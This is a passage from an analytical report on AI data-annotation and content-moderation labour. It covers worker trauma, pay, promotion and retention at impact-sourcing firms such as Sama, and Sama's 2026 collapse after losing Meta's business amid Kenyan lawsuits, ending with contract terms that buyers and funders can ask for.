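Some material can harm the person who labels it. The worst usually comes from content moderation, deciding whether posts break a website's rules. Sama moderated content for Meta until March 2023. GIZ describes moderators watching suicides, killings and child sexual abuse, and reports nightmares, depression, panic attacks, symptoms of post-traumatic stress and, in some cases, suicide attempts. At Appen, one moderator said the images appeared in dreams and in ordinary conversation. Another found the work hard at first but got used to it, and a manager could easily mistake that for being well.

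In 2021 and 2022, OpenAI had Sama's workers in Kenya label passages describing sexual abuse, violence and hate, so that it could build software to detect such content. TIME's 2023 investigation found that the workers earned less than $2 an hour. GIZ contrasts this with the roughly $15 an hour that NBC News reported for American contractors working on ChatGPT. Sama told TIME that workers could earn up to $3.74 an hour after tax and could see therapists. OpenAI said that Sama was responsible for their pay and mental-health support.

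The risk of psychological injury is a stronger criticism of that project than low pay. Sama's 2022 benchmark works out at about $1.03 an hour for a 45-hour week, so even $1.50 would have been well above it. But a living wage covers rent and food, and includes nothing for that risk. OpenAI's reply is also not fully satisfying, because a client that chooses the material and agrees the price strongly influences how much protection the supplier can afford.

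Private footage can also harm the people in it. In 2026 the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten reported that Sama annotators in Nairobi had seen people undressing and using the toilet in video from Meta's smart glasses. Meta replied that contractors sometimes reviewed what people shared with its AI assistant, and that it first filtered the material to protect privacy. Filters help, but some tasks require annotators to see what the filters hide. Appen gave its moderators a blurring tool, but its managers acknowledged that they had to remove the blur whenever it stopped them from judging an image.

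It is safest for firms to refuse work that involves disturbing material. In 2022 Sama set up an "ethics guild" to review new projects, and it turned some down. Humans in the Loop makes clients agree that annotators won't see violent or overtly sexual images without their explicit consent. Firms that accept the work can limit the exposure. Appen's programme for moderators includes a mental-health assessment before they start, rotating shifts, outside counsellors and ten extra days of paid leave a year.

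Support often fails because workers are penalised for using it. GIZ reports that workers in Indonesia either had wellness breaks counted against their productivity or had to make up the time unpaid, and that the counselling was too generic to deal with trauma. Confidentiality agreements discouraged people from telling their families or even a therapist what they had seen. A firm can fix much of this cheaply by lowering daily targets to allow for breaks and stating in the contract that workers may discuss the material with a doctor or counsellor.

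Consent to work with distressing material is harder to secure at an impact-sourcing firm, because people with few other job prospects may agree to almost anything, especially if refusing could leave them without a project. For consent to be real, the firm has to tell workers what they will see before they accept, and offer another project at the same pay to anyone who declines. A client can check by asking how many workers turned down such a project in the past year, and how many of them were still working at the firm three months later.

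## Moving up or moving on

Short contracts and tight targets are easier to put up with in a job that leads to a better one. Meyers and colleagues found that many impact-sourcing firms saw themselves as a bridge, giving people their first experience of formal work and hoping they would soon leave for university or a better-paid job.

A programme can promise promotion inside the firm, a better job elsewhere, or harder annotation work at higher pay. The table shows what would support each promise.

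| Promise | What the firm should record | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion | Job and pay, two years on, of everyone hired in the same quarter | The same figures at a conventional firm |
| A better job elsewhere | Pay, hours and contract of everyone who left, six months and two years later | Similar people who never worked at the firm |
| More skilled annotation | Hourly pay before and after the move, and how long the higher pay lasted | People from outside who do the same skilled work |

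The records have to cover people who left, or the results will look too good. Suppose a firm hires 100 people, 60 leave within two years without a promotion, and 20 of the remaining 40 become quality analysts or team leaders. The firm can truthfully say it has promoted half of its long-serving staff, but it has promoted only a fifth of the people it hired.

### How many people a firm can promote

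There appear to be no public figures on the share of annotators that iMerit, Digital Divide Data or CloudFactory promote. More is known about the career help that firms offer. According to Meyers and colleagues, iMerit gave staff online courses and a way to assess their own skills, and Samasource paired workers with team leaders in its other offices to talk about their careers. These schemes may work well, but descriptions of them don't show how many workers were promoted.

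The closest thing to promotion data comes from conventional firms in India. Of the 25 annotators Wang and colleagues interviewed, 22 had been promoted at least once. Promotion to quality analyst typically came after six months, though one person was promoted after three. Only two had risen above senior quality analyst.

The figure of 22 out of 25 is probably much higher than the usual rate, because the researchers deliberately included people at different levels of seniority. It also counts past promotions, and only 13 of the 25 were above annotator level when interviewed, perhaps because some had changed companies and started again at the bottom.

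The number of senior jobs also limits promotion. Suppose a centre has 100 annotators and 20 quality analysts, roughly the ratio in the Indian companies. If people spend an average of 15 months as annotators, 80 of them leave that job each year. If analysts stay for two years, ten of their posts open up each year. Even if the firm fills every post from within, it can promote only ten of those 80 annotators, or one in eight.

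Growth makes promotion much easier. If the same centre doubles in size over a year, it needs 20 more analysts, which triples the number of openings. The Indian annotators worked during a boom, and one said that the number of annotation companies in his town had grown from two or three to between six and eight in a year. A buyer should therefore be wary of promotion rates from a firm's best years.

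Promotion mattered to the Indian annotators partly because it was the only way to earn more. One woman said she had never received an annual raise at any company. Another said that companies preferred beginners because they were cheaper, and hired experienced people mainly for short projects. If that is common, two years as an annotator can make it harder to get the next annotation job on decent terms.

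### What Indian annotators hoped for

More than half of the 25 annotators had expected the work to lead to a job as an AI engineer. Recruiters encouraged this expectation. Job advertisements presented annotation as part of building AI, and one applicant had to say which self-driving cars he liked. The annotators soon found that labelling data taught them little of what an AI engineer needs to know.

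Only one of them had moved into data science, and Wang and colleagues credit the online courses he had taken in data analytics, not his annotation work. A manager in Kenya estimated that about 10% of annotators could take on more technical jobs, such as software engineer or data analyst, but the researchers suspected the true figure was lower. All of their annotators already had technical degrees, so the move would presumably be even harder for someone who left school at 16.

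Annotators disagreed about which skills they could use elsewhere. One thought anyone who had outlined objects on one project could do it on another, and that learning more techniques would help his career. But many people did the same kind of task for months, and practice with one annotation program didn't always help with the next. A senior annotator said a sixth-grader could do the work with some training.

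These views can be reconciled. Skill at outlining is useful in other outlining jobs but of little use outside annotation. Habits such as checking one's own work or meeting deadlines should be useful in any office, though an employer can't see them on a CV. A firm could help by giving departing workers a reference that states their accuracy, the kinds of task they did and whether they trained others.

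About a third of the 25 annotators had lost their jobs in the pandemic. Three had found another annotation job and five were still looking, which also suggests that their skills did not transfer well to other work. Eight people in a terrible job market are weak evidence, but the managers Wang and colleagues interviewed knew little more about where annotators went. They had only anecdotes, such as people who had opened a grocery shop or gone freelance.

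### Why people stay for one year or five

If the job is a stepping stone, people should leave it fairly soon. At a public discussion in New York in March 2017, Samasource said it wanted workers to move on within two years, according to Vota's *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit* (2026). Janah wrote in 2017 that staff often stayed little more than a year. Muldoon and colleagues found that by 2023, Sama's managers wanted workers to stay three to four years and reported that many stayed more than five.

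| Workers | Length of stay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Samasource, 2017 | About 1 year | Meyers and colleagues |
| Sama, 2020 | 25 months on average | Vota |
| Sama, 2023 | 3 to 4 years (managers' aim) | Muldoon and colleagues |
| Digital Divide Data, 2017 | 4.5 years on average | Meyers and colleagues |
| Annotation companies in several countries, 2020–21 | 12 to 18 months | Wang and colleagues |

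The change at Sama made commercial sense. A firm that keeps its staff trains fewer replacements, and Everest Group's *The Case for Impact Sourcing* (2017) lists lower staff turnover among the reasons impact sourcing costs less than conventional outsourcing. Meyers and colleagues cite an estimate from the same consultancy that turnover is 15% to 40% lower among impact workers. The estimate covers outsourcing in general, and annotation may differ. Still, a firm that promises clients low turnover can't easily promise donors that its workers will move on.

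Long stays are good news if people stay because the job is good. Meyers and colleagues suggest that training, benefits, decent pay and a workplace near home help to keep impact workers. They also mention that the job compares well with the workers' other options, but that would keep people in a bad job too if the alternatives were worse.

A long stay at Digital Divide Data can probably be good for workers. A part-time degree on one of its scholarships can easily take four years, and staying with the firm may be a scholarship student's quickest way to a better job.

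Workers could stay at Sama for years without gaining much security or getting ahead. In 2025, Fairwork interviewed a man who had worked there since 2021 on one fixed-term contract after another and had never been offered a permanent job. Another man who had joined the same year had recently had a raise but still had to borrow to cover his needs. A worker in Uganda knew colleagues who had been there for more than ten years and had no savings. These workers may not be typical.

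Annotation can be a long-term job. A manager told Wang and colleagues that the annotators his company employed directly in the United States had been there for more than three years, one of them since the company began, while those it hired through outside suppliers were always changing.

To find out why people stay, a buyer can ask for average pay by year of service, and for how many people resigned compared with how many the firm chose not to renew. The buyer can also check what happened when another employer opened nearby. If dozens of experienced annotators left within a few months, they had probably been staying because they had no better option.

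### Two ways to misread length of stay

Managers who say that many of their staff have been there for over five years may be right and still give the wrong impression of how long most hires stay. Suppose five of an office's ten desks are each held by one person for five years, while the other five each get a new person every six months. Over five years the firm hires 55 people, and 50 of them leave after six months. Yet on any given day, half the people in the office are ones who stay for five years. To measure retention fairly, a firm would follow everyone who started in the same month and count how many are still there after one, two and three years.

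Turnover figures also need a stated time period. iMerit claims staff turnover below 3%, which as an annual figure would mean an average stay of more than 33 years (1 ÷ 0.03), longer than the firm has existed. A monthly figure would mean a more believable stay of about 33 months.

Short stays give more people a turn. A centre with 1,000 jobs can employ 5,000 people over five years if each stays for one year, but only 1,250 if each stays for four. The total work and pay are the same either way. Moving people on quickly therefore does more good overall only if they keep some of the benefit after they leave, or if the first year in the job helps more than later ones. The higher earnings of people who left Sama during the Nairobi trial suggest that some of the benefit lasts.

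### What alumni surveys miss

Firms usually support the stepping-stone claim by surveying former workers. S4YE reported that 85% of Samasource's former workers had continued working or studying. Vota traces this figure to a type of survey that ImpactMatters, a non-profit that audited charities' evidence, examined in 2016. ImpactMatters found that only 32% of the former workers sampled had completed the survey.

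Suppose 85% of the 32% who answered were working or studying. They would make up 27% of the whole sample (0.32 × 0.85). Nobody knows what the other 68% were doing, so any estimate for the whole sample depends on what one assumes about them.

| Share of non-respondents working or studying | Share of all former workers |
|---|---|
| None | 27% |
| Half | 61% |
| 85%, the same as respondents | 85% |
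| All | 95% |

Neither extreme is likely, but it's hard to say which way the survey is biased. People who are out of work may be embarrassed to respond or may have lost the phone number the firm has for them. People with demanding jobs may be too busy to respond, which seems to have happened in the first follow-up of the Nairobi trial.

Low response rates are common in this kind of survey. Year Up, an American job-training programme, contacted all 9,479 of its graduates since 2002 for its *2016 National Alumni Survey* (2020). Only 29% completed the survey, even though the programme offered gift cards and a dinner with its founder.

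Phone calls can reach a much larger share of people. The Nairobi interviewers reached 86% of the referral group in the final round. If 85% of respondents in a survey with that response rate were working or studying, the true share for the whole group would be between 73% and 87%.

A firm that can't afford to follow up with every former worker who doesn't reply can follow up with a random sample of them. Suppose 320 of 1,000 former workers answer an online survey, and 85% of them are working or studying. The firm then picks 100 of the other 680 at random and keeps calling until it has reached nearly all of them. If 60% of those it reaches are working or studying, the estimate for all 1,000 is 68% (0.32 × 0.85 + 0.68 × 0.60).

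Even a complete survey would need a comparison group. In the Nairobi trial, 70% of the control group had work after two and a half years, not counting those who were only studying. A figure of 85% for former workers might therefore reflect a modest gain or almost none. "Working or studying" also includes people with little work, such as someone who sells phone credit on the street two days a week.

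Samasource said in New York in 2017 that the fourfold rise in its workers' incomes came after four years. The average worker stayed for about one year, so the figure depends on finding people about three years after they left. Those still in touch with Samasource by then may well be the ones who have done best.

### What clients want by 2026

Annotation has changed since Samasource made these claims. AI systems now do much of the routine labelling, and people correct the results or handle items that are difficult for the software. Developers of chatbots and AI agents also need people who can judge a legal argument, a medical answer or a piece of code. This could open the third route, in which an annotator moves on to harder and better-paid tasks, but much of the new work goes to people who already have the expertise.

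The consultancy Oxford Economics surveyed 914 annotators in the United States for *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025). Scale AI, a large annotation company, commissioned the study, and all the respondents worked on its platform, Outlier. Of these annotators, 84% had at least a bachelor's degree, twice the share in the American workforce. Over 40% had a master's or doctorate, compared with 17% of the workforce.

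Meyers and colleagues reported in 2017 that only a third of people doing small digital tasks had a degree. The two figures cover different countries and kinds of work, so comparing them doesn't show how fast the industry has changed. Outlier also recruits people for their expertise, and a survey of people outlining cars would have found fewer doctorates. But demand for qualifications now extends well beyond expert platforms. The OSWorld-Pro supplier, for example, wanted a degree even for "non-technical" work.

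Half of the respondents hoped to move into a job in AI or technology. Like the Indian engineers' hopes, this shows why people take up annotation, but not what jobs they get afterwards. The study suggests that annotators could become prompt engineers, who write and refine the instructions given to AI models. It also reports that in 2024 only about 6,300 American job advertisements mentioned prompt engineering, while nearly 200,000 people in the country did freelance annotation work, or about 32 annotators for each advertisement. Annotators would also be competing with other applicants for these jobs.

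Specialist work is rarely a secure job. Scale AI's study counts only about 9,000 full-time jobs in the American annotation industry, besides the 200,000 freelancers. Freelancing suits the respondents, 94% of whom had other professional or academic commitments. It would suit an excluded worker much less if moving up to skilled annotation meant giving up a salary for occasional, better-paid tasks.

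Higher pay can also end with the project. When Sama dropped its work for OpenAI in early 2022, most of the roughly three dozen people on it moved to lower-paid projects and others lost their jobs, according to Vota. A firm that wants to show that annotators are moving up should therefore count only those whose base pay has risen permanently, not those receiving a temporary supplement.

Impact-sourcing firms can move into specialist work too. Scale AI's study names iMerit, which built its workforce around young people from low-income families, as a specialist in medical imaging. It would be useful to know which workers label its scans. If they started on simple images and trained for several years, iMerit has shown that the third route works. If they are medical graduates hired for the purpose, the firm has moved up but its original workers may not have.

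### Whether short courses can still lead to work

A 50-hour course like Sama's can't qualify a school-leaver as a lawyer or a radiologist. Even when simple work was plentiful, nobody showed that Sama's course helped people who weren't referred to a job there. Now that clients are asking for degrees, a general course in computer skills and drawing boxes around objects in images seems even less likely to help.

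Nearly all of Scale AI's respondents named attention to detail as an important skill, and 88% named the ability to follow complex instructions. Trainees can practise both in a short course. But the question was about skills that any project needs, and most respondents also had a degree or professional experience.

Short courses make more sense for people who already know something the client needs. A refugee who used to be a doctor, a pharmacist at home with a small child, or a farmer who can recognise a crop disease may need only a week or two to learn the annotation software and the project's rules. Recruiters would have to ask about such expertise, because a survey about poverty and unemployment is unlikely to reveal it.

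Annotators can also still find work correcting AI suggestions, which requires knowing the project's rules well. A firm can teach these rules in a few days, and a degree may not help much. It is harder to persuade the client to accept annotators without one. Before designing a course, the firm could ask the client to accept a good score on a set of gold labels instead, and then give school-leavers and graduates the same test. If no client will accept this, trainees without degrees may do well on the course and still have no job to apply for.

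Most school-leavers need a longer education to get into specialist work, so Digital Divide Data's scholarships look more promising than a two-week course. They are also expensive. A firm that gives annotators five hours of paid study in a 45-hour week gets only 40 hours of labelling, so each hour of labelling costs 12.5% more in wages, before any tuition fees. Clients are unlikely to pay that much extra for the same labels, so the money would probably have to come from donors or the firm's profits.

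## Winning clients and surviving the loss of one

Scholarships, childcare and long training cost money, and an impact-sourcing firm competes for orders with conventional firms that may spend little on them. It has to persuade clients to pay more, find someone else to cover the difference, or save money elsewhere.

### The sales pitch and what clients look for

Advocates tell clients that impact sourcing is cheap, has low staff turnover and improves the client's reputation. Much of this case comes from organisations that wanted the practice to spread. The Rockefeller Foundation commissioned its 2011 report to help build the field, and later paid for programmes based on the same idea.

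The claim about cost combines the saving from offshoring with any saving from impact sourcing itself. A client in California can save a lot by sending work to Nairobi, but a conventional firm there offers the same saving. For impact sourcing to be cheaper still, the firm must pay lower wages or replace fewer workers. Sama's managers said they paid more than local competitors, so the extra saving would have to come from lower turnover, which Everest Group also emphasises.

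Lower turnover can offset much of the cost of higher wages. Suppose a conventional firm pays each annotator $300 a month, spends $600 on recruiting and training them, and keeps them for a year. Each annotator then costs $350 a month (300 + 600 ÷ 12). An impact-sourcing firm that pays 10% more but keeps people for two years spends $355 (330 + 600 ÷ 24), because the longer stay offsets $25 of the extra $30 in wages. If its recruits need $900 of recruiting and training, the cost rises to about $368, or 5% more than the conventional firm's. An impact-sourcing firm can therefore come close to a well-run rival on price, but it probably can't undercut that rival while also paying and training people better.

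Reputation matters less to clients than advocates hope. Meyers and colleagues found that clients cared most about quality, followed by timeliness and cost, and often paid little attention to who did the work. Vota quotes a phrase from their interviews that describes impact as "the cherry on top". They consulted only nine client organisations, including Microsoft, eBay and Pinterest. But people talking to researchers about a good cause have more reason to exaggerate their interest than to hide it, so impact's low ranking is believable.

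Advertising the workers' poverty can even lose a firm an order. Meyers and colleagues report that some technology companies had preconceptions about whether people with low incomes and few skills could do good work or deal with other cultures. Clients also worried about security and how complicated the arrangement would be to run. A firm would do better to start with a free sample of labels and its error rate, and mention its hiring policy once the client is satisfied with both.

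A vendor's social mission can also make bad publicity worse. TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* describes how Sama marketed itself as an ethical partner that provided living wages, medical cover and mental health support. When journalists reported on conditions there, they also named Meta and OpenAI, and the contrast with Sama's promises made the stories more newsworthy. Clients who want the reputational benefit should check a vendor's promises before repeating them.

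### Who pays for training and higher wages

The client pays these costs if the firm can include them in its price. This is the most stable arrangement, since the money continues for as long as the work does, but it is hard to achieve when the client compares quotes from firms without the same costs.

According to Vota, Samasource said at the New York discussion in March 2017 that donors had heavily subsidised it for eight years. It was only about nine years old, so its growth up to then is poor evidence that clients would have paid the full cost. The Rockefeller Foundation's Digital Jobs Africa aimed to reach one million people in six countries on a budget of about $100 per person, which could work only if employers and their clients paid for most of the jobs.

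A subsidy makes sense when it pays for something no client would buy, such as a degree for an annotator or extra training for someone the firm would otherwise reject. It makes much less sense when it lets the firm quote a price below its costs, because the donor is then giving money to the client, which may be one of the richest companies in the world. A donor can ask the firm what would change without the grant. If the price would go up but the training would stay the same, the client is getting the benefit.

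Investors can cover a firm's losses while it grows, as they might have done for Sama after it became a for-profit company in 2019. They expect to recover the money later through higher prices or lower costs, and wages are usually an annotation firm's largest cost.

If none of these sources is enough, the workers make up the difference. At Sama, they did so through base pay below the living wage and unpaid time between projects. This subsidy does not appear in a firm's accounts, so buyers should be suspicious of a firm that makes generous promises but charges a low price.

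### Nine years of work for Meta

Meta first hired Sama in 2017 to label data, and about 1,500 staff worked on this, according to Vota. Sama also took on content moderation for Facebook. In 2019 Daniel Motaung, a South African moderator, led an attempt to unionise the Nairobi office. His dismissal letter said he had put the firm's relationship with Facebook at great risk, according to TIME. Sama says it dismissed him for bullying and coercing colleagues. Even if he did, the letter suggests that managers were thinking about their largest client when they handled the dispute.

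Sama dropped its work for OpenAI in early 2022. In January 2023 it also lost or gave up content moderation, which eliminated about 200 jobs. Accounts differ on who made the decision. *Meta closes east African content moderation hub run by Sama* (Criddle and Murgia, 2023) says Meta closed the operation, while WeeTracker's *How Losing One Client Suddenly Collapsed 1000+ Jobs In Kenya’s AI Hub* (2026) says Sama quit moderation to concentrate on annotating images and video.

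The change took Sama out of its most harmful line of work but left it dependent on the same client, Meta. Sama continued to annotate data for Meta, including video from Meta's smart glasses. It also worked for Google, Microsoft, GM and Ford, but WeeTracker calls Meta its biggest client.

### The Kenyan lawsuits

Former moderators began suing before the moderation work ended, and their cases were still open when Sama closed.

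| Who sued | Whom they sued | Main complaint | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motaung, May 2022 | Meta and Sama | Human trafficking, poor conditions and union busting | Can go to trial, after an appeal ruling in September 2024 |
| Two Ethiopians and a Kenyan rights group, December 2022 | Meta | Facebook spread hatred during Ethiopia's civil war | Can go to trial, after a ruling in April 2025; hearing due on 12 November 2026 about new evidence |
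| About 184 moderators, March 2023 | Meta, Sama and Majorel, which took over the moderation | Unfair dismissal and blacklisting | Can go to trial, after the same appeal ruling; court postponed a further ruling in February 2026 |
| 30 former moderators | Meta and Sama | Trauma and exploitation | Claim for 3.6 billion shillings; no outcome reported |

Nothias explains the first three cases in *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*. The later dates come from the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre and from Gathimba (2026), *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*. Muthoni reports the claim by 30 moderators in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*.

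Most of the argument so far has been about whether Kenyan courts can hear claims against Meta. Meta argued that it was not based in Kenya and did not employ the moderators. The judges disagreed, and one held that Meta was the moderators' "true employer", partly because they reviewed posts on its software. The ruling is relevant to other clients because they also require suppliers' staff to use the client's software, follow its rules and meet its targets.

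In June 2023 a judge ordered Sama to keep paying the moderators and halt the redundancies for the time being, and told Facebook to provide medical and psychological care. Meta then agreed to mediation, but Obulutsa, Ross and Potter (2023) reported in *Mediation fails between Meta and Kenyan moderators, rights group says* that the talks had failed by October. None of the rulings reported so far decides whether the main allegations are true.

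It is also unclear how much Sama might have had to pay. Nothias reports that the petitioners in the Ethiopian case, which names only Meta, want a fund of 1.6 billion for victims, while WeeTracker reports that the moderators are seeking $1.6 billion. At least one of these accounts may have attached the figure to the wrong case, so the court papers are needed to confirm whether any of it was claimed from Sama.

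### The redundancies of April 2026

In February 2026, two Swedish newspapers reported what Sama's annotators had seen in footage from Meta's glasses. Meta ended its contract with Sama less than two months later. The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract* quotes Meta as saying that Sama "don't meet our standards", a claim Sama rejected. According to Capital FM, Sama tried and failed to keep the work. On 16 April it issued redundancy notices to 1,108 people in Nairobi.

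Most of the workers affected by the cuts were on the Meta project. Muldoon and colleagues put Sama's whole East African workforce at 2,000 to 4,000 in 2023, so the cuts would have covered 28% to 55% of it, though the workforce may have changed since. Sama did not disclose the contract's value.

Kamau (2026) reported in *1,100 face job losses as Meta severs ties with Kenyan content moderator* that the jobs were due to end about two weeks later, at the end of April. According to Tech-ish, Section 40 of Kenya's Employment Act requires an employer to first give written notice to the workers, the labour office and any relevant trade union, and to pay severance of at least 15 days' pay for each year worked. The employer must give at least a month's notice or pay a month's wages instead.

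The legal minimum severance is small. If all 1,108 people had two completed years of service and earned 30,805 shillings a month, Sama's lowest salary in Kenya since August 2025, fifteen days' pay for each year would come to about one month's wages per person, or 34 million shillings (about $265,000) in total. Paying a month's wages instead of notice would double the total. Someone who had worked for eleven months would get no severance, because only completed years count, and a worker whose short contract ran out might not count as redundant.

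A mistake in the redundancy procedure can cost much more. *Kenya court says restructuring alone cannot justify layoffs* (Ndege, 2026) reports that a Kenyan court ordered a Nokia company to pay one former employee 9.8 million shillings (about $76,000) after finding his redundancy unfair and unlawful. A firm that has lost a client can give a clearer reason for layoffs than restructuring, but it should still record how it chose whom to lay off and what other work it offered them.

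Sama promised its staff counselling and medical cover. WeeTracker noted that the company had disclosed no details of severance, and no public report shows what the workers eventually received. No one appears to have followed the 1,108 workers to see how many found other jobs. The Nairobi trial is a poor guide to how they fared because, as Vota points out, its participants left Sama one at a time. In April 2026, more than a thousand people with similar skills began looking for work in the same city at once.

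### Explaining the liquidation

In November 2026 Perrigo reported that Sama was winding down and liquidating its assets. He had seen a letter to creditors in which the company blamed lawsuits. Critics put more blame on its dependence on Meta. Vota argues that the Rockefeller Foundation and the International Finance Corporation, the part of the World Bank that invests in private companies, promoted impact sourcing without allowing for this risk. WeeTracker makes a similar point and adds that Sama's revenue was not diversified enough to absorb the loss.

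The timing supports the critics' view. Sama stayed open for about four and a half years after Motaung sued, but for less than seven months after it announced the end of the Meta contract. With more than a thousand staff suddenly idle, it would have been in trouble even without any court cases.

Sama's explanation is credible too. The 30 moderators alone are asking for more than 100 times the minimum severance estimated above. Claimants often get much less than they ask for, but any potential lender or buyer would have had to consider the possibility that Sama would lose in court. Sama also has to pay its lawyers whether or not it has a client.

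The two causes, the loss of Meta's business and the lawsuits, probably made each other worse. Income from Meta had helped pay for Sama's defence, and without the lawsuits the firm might have found a new client or a buyer more easily. The lawsuits, which Sama itself blames, also arose from the moderators' work for Meta.

Outsiders cannot properly weigh the causes because there is no public information on how much of Sama's revenue came from Meta, how much it had in reserve, how much it spent on lawyers or whether other clients left in 2026. It is also unclear whether former workers are among the creditors. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that the Oversight Lab, a group that campaigns for accountability in Africa's technology sector, has since called for compensation for data workers, investigations of the companies and tighter rules for outsourcing.

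### How much a centre needs in reserve

Invented numbers make the danger of relying on one client easier to see. Suppose a centre employs 500 annotators at $400 a month each, or $200,000 in total, and spends another $80,000 a month on rent, managers, software and power. It earns $300,000 a month, leaving a surplus of $20,000. One client provides 60% of the revenue, or $180,000, and provides work for 300 of the annotators.

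If that client leaves, revenue falls to $120,000, and the centre loses $160,000 a month while it keeps everyone on. If it makes the 300 redundant, it still loses $40,000 a month, because the rent and most of the other costs remain. They have completed an average of two years each, so minimum severance under Kenyan law is a month's pay per person, or $120,000 in total.

The centre can tell the 300 workers at once that their jobs will end in a month, or it can first spend three months looking for new work. The table shows how much cash the centre would need to last six months after the client's payments stop if it finds no new work.

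| Client's notice | When the centre gives staff a month's notice | Operating losses | Severance | Cash needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | At once | $360,000 | $120,000 | $480,000 |
| None | After three months | $720,000 | $120,000 | $840,000 |
| One month | At once | $240,000 | $120,000 | $360,000 |
| Four months | After three months | $240,000 | $120,000 | $360,000 |

In the most expensive case, the centre needs $840,000, which is three months of its normal spending. Saving that much from profits of $20,000 a month would take three and a half years. Four months' notice from the client gives the centre the same time to look for work and cuts the cash needed by $480,000, which is two years of profits.

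Spreading the work among more clients helps even more. If the largest client provided only 20% of revenue and left without notice, the centre could spend three months looking for work, make 100 people redundant and need only $200,000. It would then break even with its remaining clients.

A firm may have to depend on one client at first. If a centre with 20 annotators wins an order that requires 100 more, most of its revenue will immediately come from that client, but turning the order down wouldn't help the firm or the people it could hire. The centre can hire in stages, rent space by the month and save part of each payment until other clients provide more of its revenue.

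### Firms with other sources of money

Donor money might help an employer survive the loss of a client. Sama closed seven years after it stopped being a non-profit, while Karya, which combines donations with data contracts, was still signing up workers in July 2026. Digital Divide Data, a non-profit, was founded in 2001. DataWorks has the support of a university, which can give its staff other work or keep paying them between projects.

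But iMerit is a private company, and it has moved into specialist work such as medical imaging. Non-profits that fail may attract little attention, so the survivors reveal little about how likely a non-profit is to last. No public study appears to have tracked impact-sourcing firms by how they raise their money. Sama's fate doesn't show that a for-profit firm can't work, because Sama also differed from the others in many ways, including its size, its lawsuits and its years of content moderation.

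Donors can also leave, as several did before 2017. A centre that gets 60% of its income from one foundation has much the same problem as one that gets 60% from Meta. The Global Impact Sourcing Coalition found that membership fees are no safer.

Karya and Humans in the Loop pay most of their annotators only when there is work. When a client leaves, such a firm has few salaries to cover and can survive quite easily, but its annotators lose their income without notice or severance. A funder comparing firms should therefore ask what happened to workers' earnings after the last large project ended, as well as whether the firm is still open.

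### Guidance and law for buyers

The most detailed advice for clients is *Responsible Sourcing of Data Enrichment Services* (2021), from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies and campaign groups. It starts from the idea that clients' everyday decisions affect conditions at the supplier, and it follows a project from choosing the supplier and running a pilot to setting the price and closing the work down. It also warns that clients can't always tell whom a managed supplier employs, and that some suppliers may subcontract without permission.

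More than 30 people took part in the workshops behind the guidance, including staff from Sama, CloudFactory, Humans in the Loop and OpenAI. Soon afterwards, Sama took on its distressing project for OpenAI. People at both companies had already discussed these problems, which suggests that voluntary advice has little effect when a project has a deadline and an agreed price.

Supply-chain laws go further, but they cover few annotation clients. Since 2017, France has required its largest companies to publish and carry out a plan to prevent serious abuses, including at their suppliers. The European Union adopted a similar law, the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, in 2024, then delayed it and reduced its scope. It is due to apply from 2029 to companies with more than 5,000 employees and a turnover above €1.5 billion. For companies based outside the EU, only turnover within the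 EU counts, so the law could apply to Meta but not to a start-up that orders street images.

These laws mainly cover abuses such as forced labour or dangerous conditions. A client that lawfully ends a contract and leaves a thousand people without work may not have broken any of them. Certificates and ratings don't protect workers against this either. TechTrendsKE's *Over 1,000 Jobs at Risk as Sama Announces Nairobi Office Redundancies* (2026) notes that Sama called itself a certified B Corp when it announced the cuts, and Fairwork does not score firms on how many clients they have. For most workers, protection against the loss of a client depends on the contract between the buyer and the firm.

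### Terms to agree before work starts

A buyer or funder can use this list when negotiating. Its percentages and periods are reasonable starting points, based partly on the invented centre above.

| Term | What to ask for | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Four months for any client that provides more than a quarter of revenue | The firm can look for other work while the client is still paying |
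| Minimum volume | Payment for at least 70% of the forecast work each month | Otherwise the client can keep the contract, send no work and make the notice period worthless |
| Pay floor | A stated minimum for base pay, built into the price and covering training, meetings and corrections | A supplier under pressure to cut its price can't take the money from wages |
| Transition fund | A share of every invoice, held in an account outside the firm | Managers can't spend it in a bad month, and other creditors can't claim it if the firm closes |
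| Client concentration | A quarterly report of the largest client's share, with a plan to bring it below 30% and extra reserves until then | One decision by one company can't close the whole centre |
| Legal claims | A list of open cases, including those about work that has ended | Claims can outlast the contract that caused them |
| Subcontracting | No subcontractors without the buyer's consent, and the same terms for their staff | Otherwise the other protections may miss the people who do the work |
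| Follow-up | A survey of workers six months after a large project ends, paid for in advance | A firm that has just lost a client won't have money for research |

In the invented centre, covering severance through the transition fund costs only 2.8% of what the client pays. Each of the 300 annotators is owed another half month's pay in severance for every year of service, which adds up to $60,000 a year, or $5,000 a month. Doubling the contribution to 5.6% would also build up a month's wages for everyone within two years. The buyer should check that the firm adds the contribution openly to its price, because if the firm lowers wages to finance the fund, workers only get their own money back.

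Clients will object most to minimum volumes, because projects change and the next version of an AI system may need fewer labels. The client and the firm can share the risk by setting the minimum for three months at a time. If the client wants complete freedom to stop, it should pay more per label, and the firm should put the extra into its reserves.

A client also needs to be able to leave if the supplier mistreats staff or leaks data. The contract can let the client stop sending work immediately after a serious breach, while still requiring it to release the transition fund and pay for the workers' notice period. Without that requirement, annotators may suffer for failings they rarely control.

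Funders can enforce some of these terms even if they don't buy labels. A foundation could make its grant conditional on reserves and a concentration limit, or guarantee part of the wages for three months after a large client leaves. For the invented centre, guaranteeing half the wages of the 300 annotators would cost at most $180,000, and nothing if the client stayed. Such a guarantee would protect jobs that clients are already paying for, whereas funding a general training course might prepare people for jobs that don't exist.
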